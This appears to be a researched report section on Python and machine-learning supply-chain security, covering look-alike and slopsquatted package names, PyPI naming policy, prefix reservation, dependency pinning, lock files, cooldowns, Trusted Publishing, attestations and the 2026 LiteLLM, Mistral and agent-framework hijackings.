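Attackers more often imitate a name than copy it exactly. PyPI's *Incident Report* on two attacks in 2026 says that most malware on the registry arrives as new packages, with either look-alike names or names that the attacker plans to persuade people to install. PyPI gives no rate for look-alikes alone. Reviewers' workload has grown quickly: according to bernat.tech's *PyCon US 2026 Packaging Summit Recap* (2026), new projects rose from about 8,000 a month in December 2024 to about 24,000 in April 2026, and malware reports grew 2.5 times. PyPI still had one full-time safety and security engineer.

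PyPI has responded partly by limiting each uploader to four new projects a day, down from 40 an hour. Cyber Security News' *PyPI Bans Inbox.ru Domains Following Massive 1,500+ Fake Project Uploads* reports that attackers uploaded 1,525 fake projects in a June 2025 campaign, 740 of them in one day. Many Python tools have a command whose name differs from the package's name, and the attackers exploited the fact that a user who knows only the command may try to install a package with that name. Under the new limit, uploading 740 projects in a day would take 185 accounts. The attackers had created more than 250, so the limit would have made the campaign more laborious but would not have prevented it.

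Programs load a Hugging Face model by its account and model name, such as `some-lab/some-model`. If the lab renames its account, an attacker may be able to register the old name and publish a different model there, and any program that still uses the old name would load it. Gao and colleagues mention a researcher's 2023 report of this weakness but give no figure for how often anyone has exploited it. A lab can protect its users by keeping the old account, or users can request an exact revision of the model by its hash, which the attacker's replacement would not have.

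PyPI is stricter about abandoned names. *PEP 541* (Langa, 2017), the registry's policy on names, requires administrators to try at least three times over six weeks to reach an owner, and bars them from reassigning a name against the wishes of an owner who answers. It also bars them from deleting a project merely because nobody maintains it.

A language model that writes code may suggest installing a nonexistent package with a plausible name. An attacker who guesses the name can register it, which is known as slopsquatting. Names beginning with `mcp-` are an obvious target because so many real packages use the prefix that a false one attracts little notice. The prefix refers to the Model Context Protocol, a way of connecting language models to other software. *package name prefixes* (2026), a study of naming habits across seven registries, found that the number of PyPI packages with this prefix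 rose from 2 in 2023 to 3,022 by mid-2026.

Two volunteers decided to register `mcp-` package names that models might invent before attackers could, and announced the plan in the forum thread *Slopsquatting for the common good*. The reception was mostly cool. One critic called the threat theoretical and objected that the volunteers had made themselves gatekeepers, since anyone with a legitimate project would now have to ask them for the name. The volunteers didn't report how often models invent such names, so it is hard to tell how much protection their registrations provide.

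### Registering names one by one

Registering a package name before an attacker does takes a maintainer a few minutes, but the usual complaint is that there are too many names. *PEP 752* (Lev and Potiuk, 2024) gives the example of Datadog, which sells monitoring software. When somebody else launches a product, users expect Datadog to support it eventually, and an attacker can publish under the expected name while Datadog is still writing the real package. Apache Airflow, a tool for scheduling data jobs, has a related problem because its developers discuss new packages in public. In the *PEP 752* discussion, one of them reported that somebody seemed to have taken a planned name already.

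This complaint is valid for names that someone might misspell, invent or need in future. It doesn't apply to names like torchtriton that a project keeps on its own server, because the project has only a few of these and knows exactly what they are.

PyPI's rules are a more serious difficulty. Under Langa's policy, any package that is empty or has no functionality counts as name squatting, and administrators will remove it. The policy makes no exception for people protecting their own names. An older forum proposal, *PyPI as a Project repository vs. Name registry*, would have allowed placeholders labelled with their purpose, but the policy does not include it.

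PyPI enforces its rules on placeholder packages unevenly. It has quarantined *pytorch-triton-xpu*, an empty package reserved for Intel under a name that PyTorch's builds for Intel graphics processors have used, so nobody can install it and its owners can't change it. It has also quarantined *triton-on-ray*, whose description calls it a defensive registration. But there is no quarantine notice on *byted_xgpt_triton*, whose description gives dependency confusion as the reason it exists, or on *fbtriton*, a stub for Meta's version of Triton. PyTorch's own dummy package has been on PyPI since 2022.

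Quarantine usually ends in removal. PyPI (2024) reported that administrators had quarantined about 140 projects since August of that year and restored only one. Most of these were probably malware, so the figure is weak evidence of how administrators would treat an honest placeholder. But if they delete a placeholder without blocking its name, someone else can register the name, and the project that relied on the placeholder is worse off than if it had never done so.

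It is safer to ask PyPI's administrators to block the name, which the policy allows for security reasons. PyPI gave this advice to a participant in the slopsquatting thread who had once tried mass registration. Blocking moves the work from the maintainer to the registry's small staff, and a confused user who tries a blocked name isn't told where to find the real package. The owner of Microsoft's placeholder packages wrote in the older thread that giving users this explanation was very useful. Microsoft had needed lawyers to obtain a couple of its names, an option that few volunteers have.

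### Reserving a prefix

At the end of June 2026, PyPI accepted a more general remedy, PEP 752. It lets an organization reserve the beginning of a name, and PyPI will then reject new packages from anyone else whose names start with it. Existing packages stay, and installers need no changes. NuGet, the registry for Microsoft's .NET platform, has worked this way since 2017. One reservation of `cupy-` could replace most of the 55 names CuPy had registered. Registering those 55 from one account would take two weeks under the current upload limit.

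The rule matches only whole parts of a name, separated by hyphens. A reservation of `torch` would cover `torch-triton` but not `torchtriton`, so it would not have stopped the 2022 attack. The name PyTorch later chose, `pytorch-triton`, happens to fit the new rule better because a reservation of `pytorch` would cover it.

Reserved prefixes work best where one organization publishes everything under the prefix. *package name prefixes* counted 264 packages beginning with `google-cloud-`, nearly all from Google. Thousands of people have published the 17,450 packages beginning with `django-`, named after the web framework, and about a thousand more packages are added each year. If Django's foundation reserved the prefix, PyPI would reject those new packages. An earlier draft let an owner keep a prefix open to everyone while marking its own packages as official, but the accepted version dropped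 this option. PyTorch would face the same choice over `torch-`, because outside projects such as torch-geometric also use that prefix.

PyPI's staff will have to judge the applications. Lev's policy, still a draft in July 2026, limits applications to organization accounts and puts paying organizations first in the queue. The fees are supposed to fund more reviewers. Organizations that don't pay would have to be universities, public bodies, nonprofits or large, popular open-source projects with many packages. PyTorch should qualify easily, but a volunteer with one moderately popular library probably would not. One participant in the *PEP 752* discussion objected that this places companies above volunteers and adds to the load on PyPI's support staff. Another, giving feedback from the error-tracking company Sentry, asked what happens when the person who controls a prefix stops responding.

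### Tying a package to one server

The last remedy, PEP 708, was meant to work through the installer. Package servers would declare which of their packages were the same project, and an installer could refuse a name that appeared on two servers without such a declaration. PyPI added its part in 2024, but pip and uv never added theirs, and no other server seems to have adopted the proposal. In *Proposal: Withdraw/reject PEP 708*, a PyPI administrator counted 880 entries in PyPI's new field for these declarations. Only 13 pointed to another package server, and seven of those came from one user. Most people had used the field to link to their source code.

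The standard depended on servers such as PyTorch's publishing the declarations and installers reading them, but neither PyTorch nor the installer developers had much reason to act first. The developer who implemented the standard in PyPI had planned to do the same for pip, but ran out of time and backing. The standard was rejected on 2 April 2026, after three years of provisional acceptance.

Installers are turning to server priority instead. The user ranks the servers, and the installer takes each package from the first one that has it. uv already works like this, and pip's developers plan to follow. If users had ranked PyTorch's server first, the installer would have chosen the real torchtriton. Ranking fails if two servers carry the same two package names and each has the real version of one and a malicious version of the other, because either order lets one malicious package through.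 uv users can avoid this by assigning individual packages to servers, but every user has to set it up, and a participant in the PEP 708 thread called the configuration fiddly. Alternatively, pip can use a project's server in place of PyPI. That removes the confusion, but the project then has to host copies of all the other dependencies too.

The remedies protect against different attacks, as these examples show:

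| Attacker's package on PyPI | Placeholder or blocked name | Reserved prefix | Server rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| `torchtriton`, copied from PyTorch's server | Stops it | Stops it only if PyTorch reserved that exact name | Stops it |
| A new `cupy-` name with a plausible hardware suffix | Stops it if CuPy guessed the name | Stops it | No effect |
| `cuppy`, a misspelling | Stops it if CuPy guessed the name | No effect | No effect |
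| An `mcp-` name that a language model invented | Stops it if someone guessed the name | Stops it if someone controls `mcp-` | No effect |

Preventive squatting is therefore worth doing for names on a project's own server, where it takes little effort and maintainers already know which names to register. With misspellings, each additional name soon adds little protection. None of the fifty projects in Gao and colleagues' count discussed the practice often enough for it to show up, but most of them probably have no server of their own and so no such names to protect. The few projects that, like PyTorch, send users to a second server have the most to gain. For them, routinely checking PyPI for the name of each new dependency before it goes live would catch the mistake that left the name torchtriton open to an attacker.

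## Choosing, removing and pinning dependencies

In 2024, a contributor known as Akx sent PyTorch two pull requests (117535 and 117536) to make two of its required packages optional. The packages were fsspec, which lets a program treat cloud storage like a local folder, and networkx, which analyzes graphs. The stated purpose was to reduce the risk of a supply-chain attack. Everyone who installs PyTorch receives both packages, so an attacker who took over either one could get malicious code onto the machines of people who never use it.

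PyTorch's maintainers rejected both proposals because they saw too little value in them. Gao and colleagues quote the reply about fsspec, in which a maintainer wrote that the package isn't large, that many people install PyTorch with its distributed training tools anyway, and that distributed checkpointing was gaining users. Distributed checkpointing saves the state of a model that many machines are training together, and it can use fsspec to write to cloud storage.

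The remark about size misses Akx's point, because a small package can steal passwords as easily as a large one. The remarks about use are stronger, because someone who needs fsspec has to install it whether or not PyTorch requires it, and many others would still get it through other packages. In their 2026 conference slides, *Bringing Google's Colossus to PyTorch*, Luthra and Kotturu describe fsspec as pervasive in PyTorch and note that many other machine learning packages bring it in.

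Leaving packages out also causes failures. The Arch Linux distribution had omitted several requirements from its PyTorch package, and a user found that `torch.compile`, which speeds up models, did not work without one of them. The user's report, Arch Linux's *[python-pytorch] Missing mandatory Python dependencies* (2023), lists networkx among PyTorch's requirements at the time but not fsspec, so fsspec was a fairly recent addition when Akx proposed dropping it.

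PyTorch could probably have made fsspec optional easily. A separate module, shown in PyTorch's *Source code for torch.distributed.checkpoint.fsspec*, imports the package and could have displayed an error message telling users what to install. The refusal was still reasonable because so many people need fsspec anyway, but the maintainer didn't mention who controls fsspec or how well they protect its releases. Neither package seems to have become optional since. Fedora, another Linux distribution, keeps a copy of PyTorch's requirements that still includes fsspec 0.8.5 or later.

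### Counting dependencies

Machine learning software can need so many packages that dropping one seems pointless. Gao and colleagues counted 305 direct and transitive dependencies for transformers and 14 for requests. None of the PyPI packages in their comparison group of Linux projects had more than 150. The counts include development dependencies, such as tools for testing and building documentation, so someone who only installs transformers gets far fewer than 305 packages.

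A simple calculation shows why the number matters. Suppose that each dependency has a 0.1% chance of being taken over in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that an attacker takes over at least one of *n* dependencies is then:

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

This gives a risk of 1.4% for a project with 14 dependencies and 26% for one with 305. Removing one dependency lowers the risk by about 0.10 percentage points in the first project and 0.07 in the second. Because a single removal achieves so little, maintainers who judge each proposed removal separately can reasonably refuse every one while the total keeps growing.

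The 0.1% figure is invented, and real dependencies vary widely. Some are maintained by paid staff, others by one volunteer with an old password. Several may belong to the same organization, in which case a single stolen credential could expose them all.

Development dependencies put a project at risk even when its users don't install them. The March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, a library for calling many companies' language models through one interface, began with a compromised security scanner on the project's build servers. A count of only the dependencies that LiteLLM's users install would have missed the scanner.

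Counts based on PyPI also omit code that a project copies into its own packages. Fedora's *PyTorch Dependency Packaging* lists the C++ libraries bundled with PyTorch, including one that its developers archived in October 2020. pip doesn't track these libraries and can't update them.

### Old versions in language model repositories

In *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared the dependencies in the GitHub repositories of 52 open-source language models with a database of known vulnerabilities. Of the 33 repositories that listed required versions in a file, 25 (75.8%) allowed at least one vulnerable version. StarCoder, a model for writing code, pinned two packages to versions with known vulnerabilities: transformers 4.28.1 and tqdm 4.65.0, which displays progress bars.

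Of the requirements that named an exact version, 19.8% were vulnerable, compared with 28.5% of those that allowed a range. Liu and colleagues conclude that ranges increase the risk, but their method can't establish this because they counted a range as vulnerable if it included any vulnerable version. pip normally installs the newest version in the range, which may well contain the fix. If a requirement pins a vulnerable version, everyone gets that version until a maintainer changes the requirement.

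Only nine of the 52 repositories in the sample had merged a pull request about a vulnerability. Those nine merged 100 such pull requests, 79 of which updated a dependency. Half of the updates came quickly, within 11 days of the fixed version's release, but the slowest took 502 days.

The study is a limited measure of danger because a project can list a vulnerable package without ever calling the faulty function. Many of the repositories also accompany a research paper, and their authors may have pinned old versions so that others could reproduce the results. Most of these vulnerabilities are accidental flaws, which give maintainers a reason to update quickly. But a supply-chain attack makes the newest version the dangerous one, so maintainers have to allow for both risks.

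### Why a library leaves its versions open

An application can pin every dependency, but exact pins in two libraries can conflict. They also delay security fixes. If a library requires exactly version 1.2 of a package and the fix is in 1.3, its users have to wait for the library's next release. If a second library pins the first, its users have to wait for two releases.

PyTorch pins networkx to one version in its test builds but not for its users, who can therefore run versions that those builds never tested. In the forum thread *Installing PyTorch under Python 3.8*, someone asked whether an older networkx would work and learned that the test builds used exactly version 2.8.8.

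Most packages that depend on LiteLLM leave its version open too. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* found 2,337 such packages on PyPI and checked whether they accepted the malicious 1.82 releases of March 2026:

| LiteLLM versions the package accepted | Packages | Accepted a malicious release |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 283 | Yes |
| Any above a minimum | 1,388 | Yes |
| A range that included 1.82 | 383 | Yes |
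| A range that ended before 1.82 | 74 | No |
| One exact, safe version | 209 | No |

In total, 88% of the packages were open to the attack. Many of these are libraries whose maintainers were following the usual advice, so not all of the maintainers can fairly be blamed.

### Lock files in pip and uv

The output of `pip freeze`, which many people use to record what they have installed, is not a lock file. PyPI warns that it contains names and versions but no hashes. PyPI doesn't let anyone replace a published file, but until recently an attacker with stolen credentials could add a new file to an old release. A project that had pinned only the version would have accepted it. According to Slashdot's *New GitHub, PyPI Policies Hope to Boost Supply Chain Security* (2026), PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, under a change merged in July. A lock file with hashes blocks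 added files regardless of the release's age.

Tools generate these files. When Willison (2026) locked two packages, a data publishing tool and a command-line program for language models, pip wrote a 519-line file. Changes to such a file are tedious to review, and a maintainer who approves every update without looking at it still has the hashes but is much less likely to notice something odd.

pip was slow to support lock files. InfoQ (2026) reports that only uv could install from the standard format, `pylock.toml`, until pip 26.1 came out in April 2026. PyPA's *Announcement* of that release calls the feature experimental and warns that a later version may change or remove it. A cautious maintainer might prefer pip-compile, an older tool that can write a requirements file with hashes.

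| Task | pip | uv |
|---|---|---|
| Create a lock file | `pip lock` (experimental) | `uv lock` |
| Install from `pylock.toml` | Since 26.1 (experimental) | Yes |
| Set a cooldown | `--uploaded-prior-to`, with a fixed date since 26.0 and a number of days since 26.1 | `exclude-newer`, with a relative period since 0.9.17 |
| Make an exception | Set the period to zero for one command | Set a different limit for one package |

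A lock file for a library's own tests and releases protects the credentials on its build servers. FutureSearch points out that the lock file doesn't protect the people who install the library.

### Waiting before installing

Updating a lock file means accepting new versions, and a dependency cooldown is meant to make updates safer by excluding releases published too recently. The option is recent in both uv and pip. According to Willison, uv gained relative periods, such as a number of days, in December 2025. *What's new in pip 26.0* (ichard26, 2026) describes pip's first version of the option, which accepted only a fixed date that somebody had to keep moving forward. PyPI suggests a three-day cooldown and advises developers to apply it to everything they install on a machine.

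On 27 March 2026, three days after the LiteLLM attack, Apache Airflow adopted a four-day cooldown for new dependency releases. *Add 4-day cooldown for uv dependency resolution* (Potiuk, 2026) made the change with one line of configuration, but also had to lower the minimum version of one dependency because the required release was less than four days old. Machine learning projects that need a new CUDA package on the day it appears would have this problem more often.

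The early tools also had faults. *How to configure uv to ignore packages newer than 7 days* (aristocrat71, 2026) describes a deployment in which uv recalculated the seven-day limit, treated the result as a change in settings, and rejected its own lock file. A few weeks later, Astral (2026) released a version of uv that records relative cooldowns differently. A busy maintainer who hit this error might well have deleted the cooldown.

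A cooldown also delays security fixes, unless the project makes an exception for them. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, now waits three days by default, except for security updates. pip has no such exception, so someone has to notice the fix and override the cooldown by hand. PyPI recommends using a vulnerability scanner alongside a cooldown.

### How many LiteLLM installs were unpinned

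PyPI used the attack on LiteLLM to estimate how many installations take whatever version is newest. People and build servers install LiteLLM about 15 to 20 million times a week, or roughly 1,700 times a minute. By PyPI's timeline, 152 minutes passed between the upload of the malicious release and its quarantine, during which one would normally expect:

1,700 × 152 ≈ 260,000 installs

PyPI recorded just over 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, about 46% of that figure. The share is 53% assuming 15 million installs a week and 39% assuming 20 million, so PyPI's range of 40% to 50% is about right.

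LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives a much shorter exposure, about 40 minutes. At the average rate, one would expect only 68,000 installs in that time, so the 119,000 recorded downloads could not have happened at that rate. The attack took place on a Tuesday morning in Europe, when traffic may have been above the weekly average, but it would have had to be at least 75% above average, even if nobody used a pin.

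FutureSearch also used a short window, 46 minutes, but counted the downloads within it and found 46,996. At 1,700 installs a minute, the unpinned share is 60%. The two counts are consistent if the files stayed available after the 46 minutes, and PyPI, which runs the registry, knows best when it removed them. Either way, about half of the installs took the newest version.

The estimate assumes that each download is an install and that each install of the new version is unpinned, but neither is always true. Mirrors and security scanners download new releases without running them, which inflates the share, while a machine with a saved copy of an older version may not contact PyPI at all. Most of the traffic probably comes from build servers that reinstall everything for each job, so half of the installs doesn't necessarily represent half of the users.

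Although 88% of dependent packages permitted the malicious versions, only about half of the installs fetched them, partly because of lock files. FutureSearch found that downloads of safe versions came disproportionately from uv, which its analysts attributed to lock files.

Pins can also last a long time. By December 2026, LiteLLM had reached version 1.108.26, but pepy.tech's *litellm* (2026) shows 8.9 million downloads of version 1.83.10 in the preceding quarter. People who downloaded the older version were safe from any later malicious release but missed months of fixes.

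### Whether someone else has to install first

The usual objection to cooldowns is that they only work if other people don't use them. Somebody has to install a malicious release and discover the problem, and if everyone waits three days, the discovery may come three days later.

The LiteLLM attack partly supports this. The first report reached PyPI 79 minutes after the upload, and users sent 13 reports through the button for flagging a package as malware. According to FutureSearch, the attack became visible because a bug made the malware keep starting copies of itself. So people who had installed the release did at least some of the detecting, and a more careful attacker might have stayed hidden longer.

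But much of the detection doesn't depend on victims, because security researchers regularly scan new uploads to PyPI and can keep doing so while ordinary users wait. When attackers published malicious versions of telnyx, a package for a communications service, reports from researchers whom PyPI trusts triggered an automatic quarantine. That took 3 hours and 42 minutes, so even a one-day cooldown would have protected users from both attacks.

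daily.dev's *Pip 26.1 Ships Dependency Cooldowns and Experimental Lockfile Support* cites an analysis in which a seven-day cooldown would have blocked eight out of ten supply-chain attacks. The figure assumes that people would have discovered the attacks just as quickly with more users waiting, which seems plausible for malware that a scanner recognizes and less so for malware that somebody happened to notice. An attacker can also write code that does nothing for two weeks. Cooldowns are still worth having at their present cost, because most users haven't turned one on and scanners get better with time to work, but the benefit would probably shrink somewhat if everybody adopted them.

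### Vetting in a small team

Teams can examine dependencies themselves rather than leave all of that work to others during a cooldown, but few can read every line of every dependency. In *Software Supply Chain Smells*, Schmid, Gaspar and colleagues (2026) argue that developers who face hundreds of transitive packages end up approving changes blindly. They propose nine warning signs that a program can look for, including a missing link to the source code, a release with no matching tag in the repository, and a missing signature or attestation. Their tool covers Java and JavaScript packages, so a Python team would have to make similar checks itself.

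For a small machine learning project, a workable process might be:

1. Before adding a package, ask whether the project needs it and whether a few lines of code would do instead.
2. Check that its page links to a real source repository and that somebody still maintains it.
3. Let each new version wait out the cooldown, except for security fixes.
4. Confirm that the new version has a matching tag in the repository and, if earlier releases had attestations, that this one does too.
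5. Read the changes in direct dependencies, looking first at build scripts and startup files, and then update the lock file.

The fourth step takes a minute or two and would have flagged the two malicious versions of LiteLLM, because neither had a matching tag or release on GitHub. Schmid and colleagues give an older example, in which developers became suspicious of a new release of the Python package ctx because nobody had touched its repository for years. The step fails if the attacker controls the repository or the release pipeline, because the tag and the attestation will then look normal.

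The dependency files in Liu and colleagues' sample had an average of about 12 entries. If each package released a new version once a month and each release took ten minutes to check, a team would spend two hours a month on checks. That is manageable for a funded project but a lot to ask of a volunteer. The checks would cover only direct dependencies, so the team would have to rely on automatic checks, the lock file and the cooldown for the rest.

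No machine learning project seems to publish a complete process for vetting dependencies. LiteLLM comes closest. After the March attack, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) announced in *Security Townhall Updates* a working group to audit the project's dependencies and build process. They also promised to pin the packages on its build servers by hash and to wait before upgrading them. The announcement doesn't give criteria for accepting or rejecting a package, so another project could copy these safeguards but would have to write its own vetting procedure.

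## Publishing without stored passwords and proving where a release came from

The malicious LiteLLM releases had no matching tag on GitHub, but hardly anyone checks for one before installing a package. An attestation records which workflow produced a file, so software can do a similar check. On PyPI, attestations depend on Trusted Publishing, the registry's replacement for stored upload tokens.

Stored tokens are a problem because they work for anyone who copies them. PyPI has described a 2025 campaign in which attackers stole upload tokens that projects kept on GitHub for their build servers. Trusted Publishing leaves nothing of that kind to steal. With GitHub as the build service, it works as follows:

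1. A maintainer opens the project's settings on PyPI and enters the repository and the name of the workflow file that publishes releases.
2. When that workflow runs, it requests an identity token from GitHub, a short signed statement naming the repository and workflow.
3. The workflow sends the identity token to PyPI, which checks GitHub's signature and compares the names with the project's settings.
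4. If they match, PyPI issues an upload token that expires after 15 minutes.
5. The workflow uploads the release with this token.

Anyone who can change the workflow, or run their own code inside it, can still publish. Trusted Publishing also doesn't disable uploads with tokens, so a token that a maintainer created years ago keeps working until somebody deletes it.

### What an attestation proves

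The workflow can use the same kind of identity token to sign its files. It creates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore, a free signing service. Sigstore returns a certificate, valid for a few minutes, that ties the key to the workflow. The workflow then signs the name and hash of each file and discards the private key, so maintainers have no key to guard or lose. A public log records the signature, which makes it hard for an attacker to forge one secretly.

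PyPI used to accept signatures made with PGP, an older system in which each maintainer manages a long-lived key. PyPI (2024) reviewed these signatures and found that many were impossible to verify. It therefore now checks each attestation at upload and rejects any that fail.

Someone who downloads the file and wants to verify it has four things to check:

- The hash in the statement matches the file.
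- The signature matches the certificate, and the certificate came from Sigstore.
- The public log contains the signature, made while the certificate was valid.
- The certificate names the repository and workflow that the project really uses.

The last check is easy to forget, but the others prove little without it, because anyone can create a GitHub repository and get a valid signature for whatever it builds. The user therefore needs to know which repository to expect, preferably from a source other than the download page, because an attacker who has taken over a maintainer's PyPI account can change the project's settings.

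A lock file can keep that information. Brett Cannon, who wrote the standard for Python lock files, explains in *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* (snarky.ca) that the format can record attestation data for this reason. If a project normally publishes through a workflow and an attacker uploads a release directly, the missing attestation shows up as a change when somebody updates the lock file.

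An exact comparison would be too strict, because Sigstore's certificate also names the Git branch or tag that the workflow ran from, and many projects make a new tag for every release. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, tested what would happen if an installer warned about every change of identity. Among PyPI packages with at least two signed releases, 83.7% would have set off a warning at some point. Accepting any tag from the same repository and workflow reduced this to 14.0%.

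A publish attestation, the usual kind on PyPI, shows only which workflow uploaded a file. A workflow could fetch a wheel built on someone's laptop and publish it with a valid attestation. This matters in machine learning because large GPU packages often need machines that the usual hosted service doesn't provide. A second kind of attestation, build provenance, describes how the file was built, and SLSA grades it in levels. *Analyzing Challenges in Deployment of the SLSA Framework for Software Supply Chain Security* (Tamanna, Fahl and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the requirements in version 1.0 of the framework. Level 1 requires an automatically generated record of the build, and level 2 requires a hosted build platform to sign that record. Level 3 also requires the platform to keep builds from influencing each other and to keep the signing keys out of reach of the project's own build steps.

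### How many projects produce attestations

Maintainers adopted these safeguards quickly, mostly because doing so took little work. According to Sigstore, a project that uses Trusted Publishing with the standard GitHub publishing action produces attestations by default, without any changes. Trail of Bits, a security company that helped design both systems, counted 19,578 projects with a Trusted Publisher when attestations launched in November 2024 (*Attestations*, 2024).

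The table combines Sigstore's launch figure with upload statistics from PyPI (2025) and Santos-Grueiro's samples.

| Date | Group | Share |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Files uploaded to PyPI that month | About 10% through Trusted Publishing |
| November 2024 | The 360 most downloaded packages | Just over 5% with attestations |
| October 2025 | Files uploaded to PyPI that month | Over 25% through Trusted Publishing |
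| September 2026 | 168 regularly updated packages | 40% with an attestation on at least one release |

The 40% figure is too high for PyPI as a whole. Santos-Grueiro included only packages with at least four releases in about two and a half years, and drew many of them from the most downloaded. A package also counted if even one of its releases had an attestation. Still, signing has become common among active Python projects, which was not true two years earlier.

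The machine learning projects whose practices are known differ in how they sign or attest to their releases. ONNX signs its releases. Ultralytics, which makes object-detection software, already had attestations when it was attacked in December 2024. LiteLLM adopted them only after its own attack, and used them inconsistently. Santos-Grueiro found 56 legitimate LiteLLM releases that lacked attestations after the project had started publishing them. An installer that treated a missing attestation as a sign of attack would have raised 56 false alarms. PyPI's attestations cover only files on PyPI, so they don't cover the many PyTorch builds that come from the project's own server.

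### What made signing difficult

Tamanna and colleagues studied the period before attestations became a default. They collected 1,523 GitHub issues about SLSA, written between June 2021 and September 2023 in 233 repositories, and used a topic model (a program that groups texts by the words they share) to sort them. They then read 179 of the issues closely and derived four kinds of difficulty:

| Difficulty | Issues | Examples |
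|---|---|---|
| Complex implementation | 901 | Generating provenance, keeping the workflow running |
| Unclear communication | 357 | Undefined terms, vague documentation |
| Limited feasibility | 219 | Verifying attestations, finding a second reviewer |
| Unclear relevance | 46 | Doubt about whether SLSA applies to the project |

One developer got the signing step to run by making what they called an educated guess from the instructions, but still couldn't tell how to refer to the file it was supposed to sign. This is a barrier of both knowledge and time, since working out the instructions can take an afternoon. The counts are rough because they assume that each of the topic model's groups contains one kind of difficulty. They also come from projects that had at least begun to use SLSA or its tools. Maintainers who saw no point in SLSA would seldom have opened an issue, so the low figure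 for unclear relevance probably understates the incentive barrier.

Some of these difficulties have since eased. The first version of SLSA required two people to review each change, which a project with one maintainer can't do, but version 1.0 dropped that requirement. Sigstore removed the need to manage keys, and the default in the publishing action removed most of the setup.

These safeguards are easiest to use with GitHub, however. At launch, even the manual method required GitHub's build service, as a participant pointed out in *PyPI now supports digital attestations*, a thread on Python's forum. The developers planned to add GitLab next and other services later. Nearly all the Sigstore identities that Santos-Grueiro collected in 2026 still came from GitHub, so a project that builds elsewhere has far fewer examples to copy.

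### Who checks the signatures

Most users never check attestations, and by default pip installs a release even if it has lost its attestation. PyPI checks attestations at upload, but it also accepts releases without them.

The registry has tried to make the information easier to understand. OpenSSF's *Clearer Security Signals* (2026) announced redesigned project pages in November, with a separate security tab. Interviews with maintainers, security researchers and package users had shown that a status label means little to people who don't know what it demonstrates. Most interviewees cared first about whether a package was useful, and judged its trustworthiness partly by download counts and the maintainer's reputation. The new pages should help people choosing a package, but not build servers, which install packages without opening a web page.

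Since November 2025, the JavaScript package installer pnpm has had an optional setting that automatically blocks a release if its publication evidence is weaker than that of an earlier release. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public repositories that had turned it on. The setting blocked the latest versions of 16 of the 1,000 most downloaded JavaScript packages. Fourteen of these failures occurred because a maintainer of semver, a small package that compares version numbers, had published a security fix for an old version by hand, without the usual evidence. To get around this, 994 of the repositories made an exception for semver.

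Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 attacks to test the rule, ten on the JavaScript registry and two on PyPI. In each, somebody published with stolen credentials. The rule flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases. The other 24 belonged to packages that had never published any evidence, so the rule had nothing to compare them with. The result assumes that the attackers added no evidence of their own. They had enough access to disguise 15 of the 17 flagged releases, because pnpm checks whether evidence is present but not whose it is.

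The remaining two were releases of Ultralytics on PyPI. PyPI accepts attestations only from a project's registered Trusted Publisher, so someone who has stolen only an upload token can't attach one. A similar check for Python would therefore be harder to evade, at least for attackers who have a token but not the whole account.

A one-day cooldown would have kept out 36 of the 41 releases, and a seven-day cooldown would have kept out 40. A maintainer who has time to set up only one of these protections on a build server should clearly choose the cooldown. But an attestation check can flag a bad release within seconds of its upload, without waiting for anyone to discover the attack. The check would become more useful as more projects sign everything they publish.

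### Signing model files

The same method works for models. A model is usually a folder of files, so OpenSSF's model signing specification has the publisher hash each file, list the hashes in a manifest and sign the manifest. The publisher can sign with a Sigstore identity or its own key. NVIDIA signs the models in its NGC catalogue this way.

Model signing would expose a substitute model published under a lab's abandoned account name, if the user knows whose signature to expect. It would not reveal that a publisher had trained its own model on tampered data. As with packages, the user has to check the signature, and there is no obvious moment to do so when a program downloads a model by name at startup.

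### Two hijacked packages in 2026

Between midnight and 1:00 UTC on 12 May 2026, an attacker uploaded version 2.4.6 of mistralai, the Python package for using the French company Mistral's language models, to PyPI. The code stole credentials from Linux machines that imported it. The release was gone by 4:00. Mistral (2026) traced the incident to a developer's device, which was affected by a worm spreading through TanStack, a set of JavaScript packages.

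Mistral already used Trusted Publishing. GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026), a copy of the project's security advisory, reports that the repository contained no tag, commit or workflow run for version 2.4.6, and that the upload bypassed the normal pipeline. So the attacker published it another way, most likely with a PyPI token or a logged-in session on the developer's device, but Mistral doesn't name the credential.

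An attestation check would probably have exposed the release. If Mistral used the standard publishing action, its earlier versions had attestations naming its workflow, and 2.4.6 couldn't have had one because the workflow never ran. Better still, Mistral could have deleted any remaining upload tokens. The JavaScript registry and crates.io, the Rust registry, let maintainers block token uploads for a package, and 18 of the 26 Rust packages with a Trusted Publisher in Santos-Grueiro's samples had this setting on. In the 12 reconstructed attacks, it would have stopped all 20 malicious releases made with only a stolen token, but none of the 21 made from a hijacked account, because whoever controls the account can turn the setting off.

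The second case involved Microsoft's agent-framework, a toolkit for building programs that use language models to carry out tasks. On 17 November, an attacker uploaded version 1.26.1 at 20:35 UTC and 1.26.2 at 21:08. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* says the exposure ended at about 21:20. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* points out that the second upload came after the first clean-up had begun, so removing the bad release had not stopped the attacker from publishing.

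In Microsoft's account of the attack, *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update*, Taylor (2026) confirmed on 25 November that someone had uploaded both versions without authorization and that the malicious code was in the packages, not in the repository. Taylor doesn't explain how the attacker got access, and the repository was still offline eight days after the attack.

The files are better evidence. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026) found no tag or release on GitHub for version 1.26.1. Genuine releases consist of a wheel and a source distribution, and appear with a new version of a companion package, agent-framework-core. Version 1.26.1 had only a wheel and still required the old version of that package. Read concludes that the attacker may have built it outside the normal process and uploaded it directly, which fits Taylor's account.

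If version 1.26.0 had an attestation, the change would have exposed this attack as soon as 1.26.1 appeared. Otherwise, an attestation check would have had nothing to compare, as with the 24 releases that pnpm's rule missed. In either case, someone would have had to look at the release to notice that the source distribution was missing, which would have been suspicious.

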